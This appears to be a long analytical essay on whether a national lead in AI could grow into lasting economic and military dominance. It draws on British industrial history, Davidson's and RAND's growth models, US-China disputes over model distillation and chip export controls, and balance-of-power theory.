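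Analysts at CSET argue that a major innovation changes the value of what countries already have, as railways did for countries rich in the materials for steel. AI could hurt the United States in particular in this way. Its aircraft carriers are the modern equivalent of Britain's old battleships, and if AI made cheap drones and missiles good enough to sink them, the United States would lose much more than China would. Like Fisher, it might still be right to develop the technology first, but it would lose part of its present military lead by doing so.

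### What rivals took from Britain

For decades Britain tried to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machines until 1843. As an apprentice, Samuel Slater had learned how the new spinning mills worked. He sailed to America in 1789 despite the ban and helped open a cotton mill in Rhode Island a year later. In Belgium, the English mechanic William Cockerill built textile machines for factories on the Continent.

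Once the restrictions ended, British firms sold machinery to nearly anyone. Mills in Russia and Japan used spinning machines from Lancashire. British investors held about £4 billion of foreign assets by 1913, and the largest share was in the United States, much of it in railways. This money helped build an economy that had already overtaken Britain's, but the returns were good, and no British government seriously tried to stop the investment.

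Some British inventions were more useful abroad than at home. In 1878 Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and his cousin found a way to make good steel from ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had large deposits of this ore in Lorraine, which it had taken from France seven years earlier. By the mid-1890s Germany was making more steel than Britain, and by 1913 more than twice as much.

The evidence that British industry had become incompetent is mixed. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industrial workers were already 50 percent more productive than British ones in 1870 and twice as productive by 1914, while British growth per person slowed from 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent. But Broadberry and Burhop (2007) found that British and German manufacturing had broadly similar productivity from 1871 to 1938. Germany had about 67 million people in 1913 and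 Britain had 46 million, so at similar productivity Germany was bound to make more. An American lead in AI could end the same way if China learned to make equally good models and chips, since China has four times as many people and generates more than twice as much electricity.

### Three accounts of how an advantage spreads

Political scientists disagree about what a country needs to benefit from a new technology. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a general-purpose technology widely matters more than inventing it first. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are useful in almost every industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, a prestigious new industry. But the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools to make products ranging from sewing machines to bicycles, and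 it became the leading economy.

Economic evidence partly supports Ding's theory. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes America and Germany overtaking Britain more to workers leaving farms and to improvements in services than to manufacturing. This fits Ding's emphasis on the whole economy, though it means machine tools explain less of the change. For AI, he would expect the largest gains to take decades and to go to the country with the most people able to apply it, so a laboratory's one-year lead would matter little. Ding is careful about going further, and warned in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) that the net effect of such a broad technology on world politics is very hard to assess. His theory would be undermined if AI agents could do the work of the engineers a country lacks, because the country could then adopt AI about as fast as it could run it.

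In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of an innovation among armed forces depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Rich countries will quickly copy one that is mainly expensive, but many will fail if it also requires new training, new career paths and officers willing to give up old roles. Dreadnoughts were mainly expensive, and a navy that already had battleships could sail them with much the same officers and similar tactics, so Germany, the United States and Japan soon had their own. Aircraft carriers required both money and major organisational change, and few countries have operated them well.

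On this theory, the two barriers, money and organisational change, could affect the spread of AI differently. Training the best model costs billions of dollars, but running a copy costs far less, so money would not keep many countries out for long once models leaked or went on sale. Reorganising an army around AI could take much longer. The advantage would then go to the force most willing to change, which might be a smaller one with less to lose. If frontier systems stayed secret and needed enormous compute to run, money would matter more, and only a few rich states could compete.

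Andrea and Mauro Gilli think that history before 1914 is misleading because weapons have become much more complex. In a 2019 article on why China had not caught up with American military technology, they compare Germany's success in copying the dreadnought with China's difficulties building a stealth fighter to match the F-22. German firms could use the steel, boilers and engineering skills they already had from civilian work. A stealth fighter needs specialised materials, engines and millions of lines of software that all have to work together. Much of the knowledge exists only in the habits of experienced teams, so stolen plans help less than one might expect.

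They would therefore expect an American lead in AI-equipped submarines or aircraft to last, even if China had equally good models. China has narrowed the gap since they wrote and now builds its own engines for its J-20 stealth fighter, but this took decades. AI fits their theory less well than aircraft do, because a stolen model works at once. A capable model could also supply some of the know-how that copiers lack, for example by working out why an engine blade keeps cracking. Making the most advanced chips, however, fits the Gillis' theory almost perfectly.

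The three theories conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a national economy, one an armed force and one a weapon. A country could lose its lead in AI models within months but keep a lead in applying AI to submarines for twenty years. The British case mostly supports Ding and Horowitz, but the Gillis argue that it is too old to count against their own theory.

### What British supremacy could not do

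When Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark in 1864, British industry was near the height of its lead. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, had warned the year before that anyone who attacked Denmark would have to fight more than just the Danes. But the fleet couldn't stop an army from marching into Jutland, the British army was far too small, and no other power would help. Palmerston backed down. By 1871 Prussia had united Germany, the largest change in the European balance of power for half a century, and Britain had played almost no part in it.

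Britain still benefited greatly from its lead. The navy protected it from invasion, suppressed much of the Atlantic slave trade and forced China to open its ports. In both world wars, control of the sea helped Britain survive long enough to be on the winning side. Britain had primacy at sea, in some periods hegemony there, and an empire over weaker societies, but it never had hegemony over the other great powers.

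An AI leader might get further than Britain did, because AI could be useful on land as well as at sea and progress might be much faster. CSET notes that industrialisation unfolded in waves over decades. Britain's rivals had two or three generations to train engineers and build railways, and a slow start did not ruin them. If a few months of AI progress were worth decades of ordinary progress, a follower might not have time to catch up.

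But today's followers also start from a much better position than Britain's did in 1850, when no other country had an industry comparable to Britain's. China has its own AI and arms industries, so its position is closer to that of Germany in 1906. Germany needed less than three years to put its own dreadnought to sea.

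## Whether an AI lead would grow or shrink

Germany could copy the dreadnought because it already had good shipyards, and finishing one dreadnought did not help Britain invent the next type of ship. AI might be different, since better AI can help people make more and better AI. In two formal arguments, whether this would make a lead grow depends largely on how fast the follower can copy.

### When a larger economy grows faster

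In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson looks for a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. At present, being large does not make an economy grow faster. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on chips and robots that do people's work. That would raise output and pay for still more chips and robots, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a simple equation:

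Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy 50 percent larger than its rival also grows 50 percent faster. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of world output.

| kt | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Ratio | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 60% |
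| 0.01 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.015 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.0165 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 | 98% |

The smaller bloc nearly triples its output and still ends up with only 2 percent of the world's total.

Shortly afterwards, when kt reaches 1/60, the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, so real growth would have to stop accelerating before then. The eventual ratio of the blocs' outputs depends heavily on when it stops. If both blocs eventually reach the same maximum growth rate, the ratio settles at about 7 if that maximum is four times the larger bloc's starting rate, and at nearly 150 if it is ten times. Davidson thinks an economy run by AI and robots might eventually double in weeks, which would leave plenty of room for acceleration. He acknowledges that most economists expect much less from AGI.

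### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

Countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so Davidson accepts that the size of the trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the leading bloc would need more than half. British history is only weak evidence that the United States could reach that share alone, but together with its allies it already has.

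No country can make everything it needs, either. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, American engineers would have to rediscover how to make its machines before they could produce more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. He thinks a government might accept this loss if very fast growth would soon make up for it. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate better terms.

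His own equation suggests that the delay could be longer. An economy cut to a third of its size would also grow a third as fast, so a break early in the acceleration might mean years of delay. The damage might also be unequal, since the larger bloc might depend more on imports.

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 percent of the world economy can outgrow the other 49 percent, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to take the first step. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that if the bloc is a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to a coalition like the one Dario Amodei proposes, because its members would remain sovereign.

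### Why the leader would have to stop copying

Davidson is most worried about copying. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can imitate them, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can buy a robot or a chip and take it apart. Even an announcement can help them a lot. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per question. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

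The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. AGI would supply an enormous amount of thinking, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German machines to build better robots. Those robots are in Germany, where they build the next generation. If several American AI companies compete for this business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made America richer, and customers might then turn to Chinese AI companies.

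Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks America and its allies might block diffusion to authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on chips, and that a small group that had seized power in a coup might also block it. He is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc from passing 90 percent of world output.

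A lead on Earth might still be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson argues that the leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. This assumes nobody could take the resources by force, and Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

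He considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it had $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month, it would pass the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere in nine months. He would bet against such fast doubling immediately after AGI, but finds it more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

### The four gaps in RAND's model

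Davidson's equation uses only the size of each economy, while Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND tracks four gaps between a leading bloc and a follower. The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how much work AI does across their economies. The hardware gap (Δh) covers chips, data centres and electricity, and the capital gap (Δk) covers other machines and buildings.

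Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two sides are equal. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a lead of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1.

| Gap | Change per year | What the terms mean |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, Δx | φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh) | Copying shrinks the gap if λx is negative. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up the leader's AI research. Experience from using AI (β) also widens the gap. |
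| Deployment, Δz | ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0) | People use better AI more (ρ). Imitation and saturated markets shrink the gap (λz), and hardware shortages limit it (τ). |
| Hardware, Δh | ψ + μΔy + λhΔh | A richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). The follower's own construction shrinks the gap (λh). |
| Capital, Δk | δ(Δy − Δk) | Investment gradually follows income. |

The income gap is Δy = αΔk + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), where α is 0.3. In a second version of the model, capital adjusts at once and the income gap is Δx + Δz. If hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in both formulas.

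The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They stay at full strength for 3 to 24 months and then fade. After that, the other terms determine whether the lead grows or shrinks.

### The point at which a lead starts to widen

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, so λx and λz are both negative. RAND shows that the lead will still widen if

βρ > λxλz

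The left side is the strength of a loop in which using AI improves it and better AI leads to more use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If λx and λz are both −0.2, the right side is 0.04, and without the loop each gap would halve in about three and a half years.

If β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the gaps double in about a year. A leader that began 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment would be 21 percent ahead after one year, 47 percent after two, and more than 20 times ahead after five. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the gaps halve in about seven years. The same leader would be about 5 percent ahead after those seven years.

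When hardware is scarce, the loop depends on income. The leader earns more, buys more chips, learns from using them and earns still more. The lead then widens if βμ > λx(λh + μ). Suppose the three λ values are −0.2, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.05 (roughly equivalent to spending 5 percent of GDP on AI hardware). If capital adjusts at once, the lead still grows, but it takes about 18 years to double. Scarce hardware would therefore give the follower much more time, but it would not necessarily stop the lead from growing.

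### What the simulations found

RAND ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. Incomes converged in 20 to 24 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted. The share that reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow capital adjustment, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and fast adjustment. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached that size.

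If the leader's economy were a hundred times the size of the follower's, and it spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire GDP on hardware each year. The American economy is currently less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates.

Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had an intelligence explosion, meaning a positive λx. Those with one took about ten years on average, and the others usually took longer. Nearly all the others relied on reinvesting income in hardware. Only two runs reached the gap through the loop between use and improvement alone, because growing use of AI soon ran into hardware limits.

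RAND also tested how much a follower could achieve if it acted only once the leader was five times as rich. A policy of "full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, restricts its hardware and weakens its ability to reinvest. "Ecosystem containment" mainly keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how many of the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap were still below it at year 20.

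| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium strength | 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

During an explosion, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average. Starting denial earlier raised the success rate to about 25 percent. Without an explosion, a late response could work very well, but a country with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to impose one. In the present rivalry, it is mainly the leader that restricts the follower's access to chips.

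### Why these percentages are not probabilities

RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, most runs included an intelligence explosion by assumption. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 percent) did. Someone who thought an explosion had a 10 percent chance but accepted the rest of RAND's ranges would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent.

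The upper limit of 0.50 depends partly on a guess about copying. RAND starts from an estimate that better software doubles the useful output of AI chips every six months, and assumes that automated researchers would make this progress four times as fast. It also assumes that half of software progress counts towards overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. This gives a λx of about 0.5. If only 5 percent remained, λx would be about 0.1.

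Nobody has data for β or ρ, so RAND drew each uniformly from 0 to 1. Their average product is 0.25, while λxλz cannot exceed 0.108 when both are negative. The chosen ranges themselves therefore favour a widening lead when hardware is plentiful.

Many of the widening leads were also small. In the diverging runs where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the average income ratio after 20 years was only 1.3, less than the current ratio between the American and Chinese economies. RAND would count these as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap was growing, but the follower would be far from helpless.

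The model leaves out alliances and war, and it assumes that AI can do any worker's job and stays under control. It also assumes that copying doesn't get easier as the follower falls further behind. If copying did get easier, a lead that grows without limit in the model might instead level off at a very large size. The inequalities are more useful than the percentages, because evidence can show which side is getting larger.

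### How far ahead the United States is

American companies make the strongest AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. This is the most direct evidence about the gap. A steady lag suggests that copying and independent Chinese research have roughly kept up with American progress so far.

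But a lag can stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, the leader's software is about 2.2 times as efficient as that of a follower seven months behind. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, seven months would bring as much progress as nearly six years did before, and the leader's software would be more than 3,000 times as efficient as the follower's.

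The United States has a larger lead in chips. The White House's economists credit it with 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, while Epoch's figures for May 2025 gave China about 15 percent. But China generates more than twice as much electricity, so it can partly make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. RAND combines chips and electricity into a single hardware gap, Δh, which can't show that the United States leads in one and China in the other. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, because a shortage of chips might limit training while a shortage of power limits everyday use.

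China may also be doing better in deployment than in model quality. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites figures from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models. In the week to 6 September, people used Chinese models on OpenRouter more than American ones for the nineteenth week in a row. Four of the five most-used models were Chinese.

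These figures are only weak evidence about Δz. Many large companies buy AI directly from its makers and don't appear in OpenRouter's data. Use of the top model, from the Chinese company Tencent, had also nearly quintupled in a week, so its position might not last.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. It makes λx more negative, because the follower can learn from the leader's results without repeating all the research. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, covers more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from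 Alibaba.

The method suits developers who are short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer explained that an American model needs to answer a hard question only once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer. But distillation can't copy all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too much might come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Beijing encourages distillation mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, which would also help China close the deployment gap.

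American companies say the practice is happening on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a busy programmer over several months. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

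On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they call the practice the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and say that it greatly shortens their development times. They describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which forward requests while hiding who sent them. They advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly change the answers those accounts receive to make the copied data less useful.

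Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

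China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Chen and Li report that it argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The two governments had already discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials there said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments.

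The two sides also disagree about how much difference distillation makes. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but they can't show how far behind Chinese models would be without it.

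Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that companies relying on distillation may struggle as Americans get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the American lead should grow as detection improves. If the lead stays the same, Chinese developers' own work probably mattered more than U.S. officials thought.

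Distillation has another limit, which could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies can copy only from models they can use. An American company could keep its best model private and use it for AI research, so rivals would see none of its outputs. That would make λx less negative, but the company would give up revenue and the experience it gains from customers, which would reduce μ and β. A government that wanted to maximise the national lead might accept these losses more readily than a company competing for customers.

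### Open models and theft

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can't take it back. Publishing weights speeds up both the spread of technology and its deployment, so it makes λx and λz more negative.

China now publishes many of the best open models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on them. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access. China's openness may therefore help the United States deploy AI, even while the United States is ahead in technology. Other countries gain too, since they can start from a good free model instead of training their own.

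Theft could close the technology gap in a day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in just over two hours. If the company holding the model limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, copying it would take about three months and be much easier to notice.

The effect of a theft would depend on how strong the other feedback was. In the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.9, a theft that took the leader's technology but left its deployment lead intact would set the leader back only about a year, because experience from wider use would soon rebuild its technical lead. With β and ρ at 0.1, the leader would never regain more than about a fifth of what it had lost.

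In the best-known prosecution, the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. The secrets mainly concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not a finished model. If such secrets helped China build better chips, they would make λh more negative and shrink the hardware gap, but only after Chinese factories had learned to make the chips.

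### Export controls and the countries in between

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In RAND's model, this should make the follower close the hardware gap more slowly, so that λh is nearer to zero. But the ban did not cover use of the chips over the internet, so a Chinese company could legally rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models there.

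On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who uses the chips. The rule also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of resale. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

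The case of Megaspeed shows how large these leaks might be. The Singapore-based company, which rents computing power to Chinese customers, arranged about $12 billion in deals for chips from the American company Nvidia. CyberScoop reports that some of those chips may have gone to China. The Associated Press reports that Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false export declarations, and that Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips brought into the country.

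Controls on hardware can also encourage copying. Chinese developers who can't get enough chips have more reason to distil American models, and Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The controls could therefore preserve the hardware gap for some years while shrinking the technology gap. In RAND's model, the net effect depends on how much the leader's technology benefits from having more chips in use.

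The new rule also shows how hard it is to coordinate in the way Davidson thinks a leader would need to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. According to the Associated Press, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce, and said he understood both sides. Members of Congress want to go further and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would not let anyone use the country to evade export controls, but still welcomed investment in data centres.

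## Why states accept or resist a dominant power

Weaker states often accept a stronger one's dominance, as Malaysia did when it went along with American rules on chips while still seeking investment in data centres. They can also balance against the stronger state by arming themselves or forming alliances. A leader in AI could keep its position much longer if most other states accepted it.

### How balancing works and why it often fails

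Balance-of-power theorists expect states to resist any country that comes close to dominating the rest, because nobody can be sure how it will use its strength later. European history gives them good support, since coalitions eventually stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. But coalitions could take many years to succeed. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. A year later Prussia fought him before its Russian ally could arrive, and lost most of its army within weeks.

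Suppose a leading state has 40 percent of the world's military power and six others have 10 percent each. Any five of the six could outmatch it. If each has an 80 percent chance of joining a coalition, independently of the rest, the probability that at least five join is about 66 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the probability falls to 11 percent. Each state would also prefer the others to do the fighting, and the leading state may punish those that join too small a coalition.

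In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), the political scientist Christopher Layne reviews other reasons why states might not balance against the United States. The United States is an ocean away from the other major powers, which tend to worry more about their neighbours. Matching its forces would be very expensive, and a country that tried could be singled out for punishment. Many states also benefit from American protection and open markets. Most second-rank powers had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, so they did not fear conquest.

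Layne doubts that a leading state's good intentions will reassure other states for long. If other states misjudge those intentions, they can still organise a coalition against it when there are several great powers, but the same mistake could be disastrous when there is only one.

He also describes quieter forms of resistance. A country can first close the economic gap and build up its armed forces later, which he thought China was doing. Allies can arm themselves to act independently, even if they don't expect the leader to attack them. States can also obstruct the leader through diplomacy and international law. In 2003 Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, but the United States had enough bases elsewhere to invade anyway.

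### The American plan to prevent a rival

In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Pentagon officials drafted a classified guide to defence planning. Its first objective was to "prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as dangerous as the Soviet Union had been, according to excerpts in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992). They wanted to keep any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union or the Middle East's oil region, because any one of these regions had enough resources to support a global power.

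The 1992 draft of the US Defense Planning Guidance proposed using both benefits and threats to keep other states from challenging the American-led order. The United States would protect other countries' legitimate interests and give enough weight to those of the advanced industrial economies that they would not challenge the order. It would also deter competitors from "even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", a phrase Militarist Monitor quotes in *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*. Hal Brands's *Choosing Primacy* (2018) describes the draft as a blueprint for extending American supremacy within an open, democratic order.

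The draft leaked in March and embarrassed the government, partly because the possible competitors included allies such as Germany and Japan. The New York Times' *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy* (1992) reports that an official told reporters it was "definitely" not policy. But Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office wrote the draft, recalls in The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?* that Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, called it "brilliant" and credited him with discovering a new rationale for America's role in the world.

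Ten years later, similar language appeared in official strategy. President George W. Bush's *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) promised forces strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries from arming in the hope of "surpassing, or equaling, the power of the United States". This goes well beyond deterring an attack, since it aims to stop others from trying to catch up. Bush also argued that the great powers now had their best chance since the seventeenth century to compete in peace.

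### Three forecasts

In 1993 Layne predicted that new great powers, including Germany and Japan, would rise and end American primacy between 2000 and 2010. In 2006 he admitted the prediction had been wrong. He and other balance-of-power theorists had not seen how strongly other countries would be drawn to align with the United States as well as to resist it. They had also overlooked internal problems in Russia, China, Germany and Japan, and had not understood that it is harder to balance against an established leader than a rising one. He still thought the underlying argument was correct and that China might yet confirm it.

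Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American primacy would be both durable and peaceful. He reasoned that the gap in power was too wide for any likely coalition to close, and that America, separated from the other major powers by two oceans, was less threatening than earlier contenders in the middle of Europe. He thought the main danger was that Americans would lose interest in world affairs. His claim about peace has held up less well than his claim about durability. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, counted that the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, mostly against much weaker states.

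*Command of the Commons* (Posen 2003) describes the military basis of American primacy. The United States could use the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet far more than anyone else, could threaten to deny them to others, and would win a fight over them. Its satellites and aircraft could find and attack targets deep inland, whereas the nineteenth-century Royal Navy could directly hit only targets within range of its ships' guns. This equipment was expensive. In 2001 the Pentagon's research budget alone was nearly as large as the entire military budgets of Germany and France combined.

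Posen also described a "contested zone" where weaker enemies could still do serious damage. It covered the air below 15,000 feet, the land, and the sea within several hundred kilometres of a hostile shore. Local forces knew the ground, often cared more about the outcome than the United States did, and could buy cheap missiles and guns. Posen expected the United States to win wars there, but not to dominate the zone as it dominated the open ocean. He therefore thought the country could protect its main alliances but probably could not sustain the more ambitious policy of primacy.

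### Checking the forecasts against China's rise

China's output has grown greatly relative to America's since 1991. The first two rows of the table use World Bank figures at market exchange rates. The last row is calculated from military spending and its share of GDP, as estimated by the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026).

| Year | United States | China | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
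| 1991 | $6.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 6% |
| 2010 | $15.0 trillion | $6.1 trillion | 40% |
| 2025 | About $31 trillion | About $20 trillion | About 64% |

China gained on the United States by about 10 percent a year in the first period and 3 percent a year in the second. Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back* reports that its share was 71 percent in 2020, and it has since lost some ground. China also looks smaller at market exchange rates than in price-adjusted figures, although Posen warned that the adjusted figures exaggerate its technological strength.

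The military gap has narrowed too. The United States spent more than six times as much as China on its military in 2009, but only 2.8 times as much in 2025 ($954 billion against $336 billion). 2025 is an imperfect year for comparison, because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine, and Congress has since approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. But China spent only 1.7 percent of its GDP, while the United States spent 3.1 percent. At the American rate, China would have spent about $610 billion.

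The policy of dissuasion failed with China, which increased its military spending every year for 31 years through 2025. The United States did little to stop the economic growth that paid for the increases. It supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies built many of their supply chains there. Trade made both countries richer, and few American leaders at the time wanted to give up these gains to prevent a rivalry that might never develop.

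Political scientists still disagree about whether American primacy has ended. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the United States remained safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. In a reply republished by the Cato Institute, Joshua Shifrinson argued that their own indicators supported the opposite conclusion. Lind (2024) compared China with the great powers of 1820 to 1990, many of which had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union rivaled the United States worldwide for decades, although its output peaked at about 44 percent of America's. China passed that percentage more than a decade ago, so by that standard it is already a superpower.

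Lind's comparison is the most useful here because a rival can prevent hegemony without overtaking the leader. Layne was wrong about the date and about Germany and Japan, but right that a new great power would emerge. Wohlforth was right for roughly two decades. American primacy lasted much longer than the nuclear monopoly, and weakened mainly because one large country grew rich, not because a coalition formed against it.

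Posen's account has held up well. In *Future Warfare in the Western Pacific*, Biddle and Ivan Oelrich expected China to restrict American forces in parts of the East and South China Seas but not to drive them from the region. The United States would still be able to protect most of its allies there. China has therefore pushed the contested zone further from its coast, but the United States still commands the open ocean. Iran's threat to ships in the Strait of Hormuz also fits Posen's account, since the strait is narrow and close to a hostile shore.

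### How Athens turned its allies into subjects

A leader can also try to prevent balancing by bringing potential opponents into an alliance. In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens and many smaller cities formed the Delian League to continue the war. Some members supplied warships, and others paid money into a treasury on the island of Delos. Athens commanded the fleet and decided how much each city owed.

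When Naxos tried to leave the Delian League around 470 BC, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back. Thasos rebelled a few years later in a dispute over trade and a mine. Athens made it tear down its walls, surrender its ships and pay tribute. In 454 BC the Athenians moved the League's treasury to their own city, and from then on gave a sixtieth of each payment to the goddess Athena. They also spent some of the League's money on public buildings.

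The historian Thucydides partly blamed the allies for their own subjection to Athens. Many disliked military service and chose to pay instead of supplying ships. Their own forces decayed, while their money built up the fleet that Athens would use against them if they rebelled. By 431 BC only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still had substantial fleets of their own.

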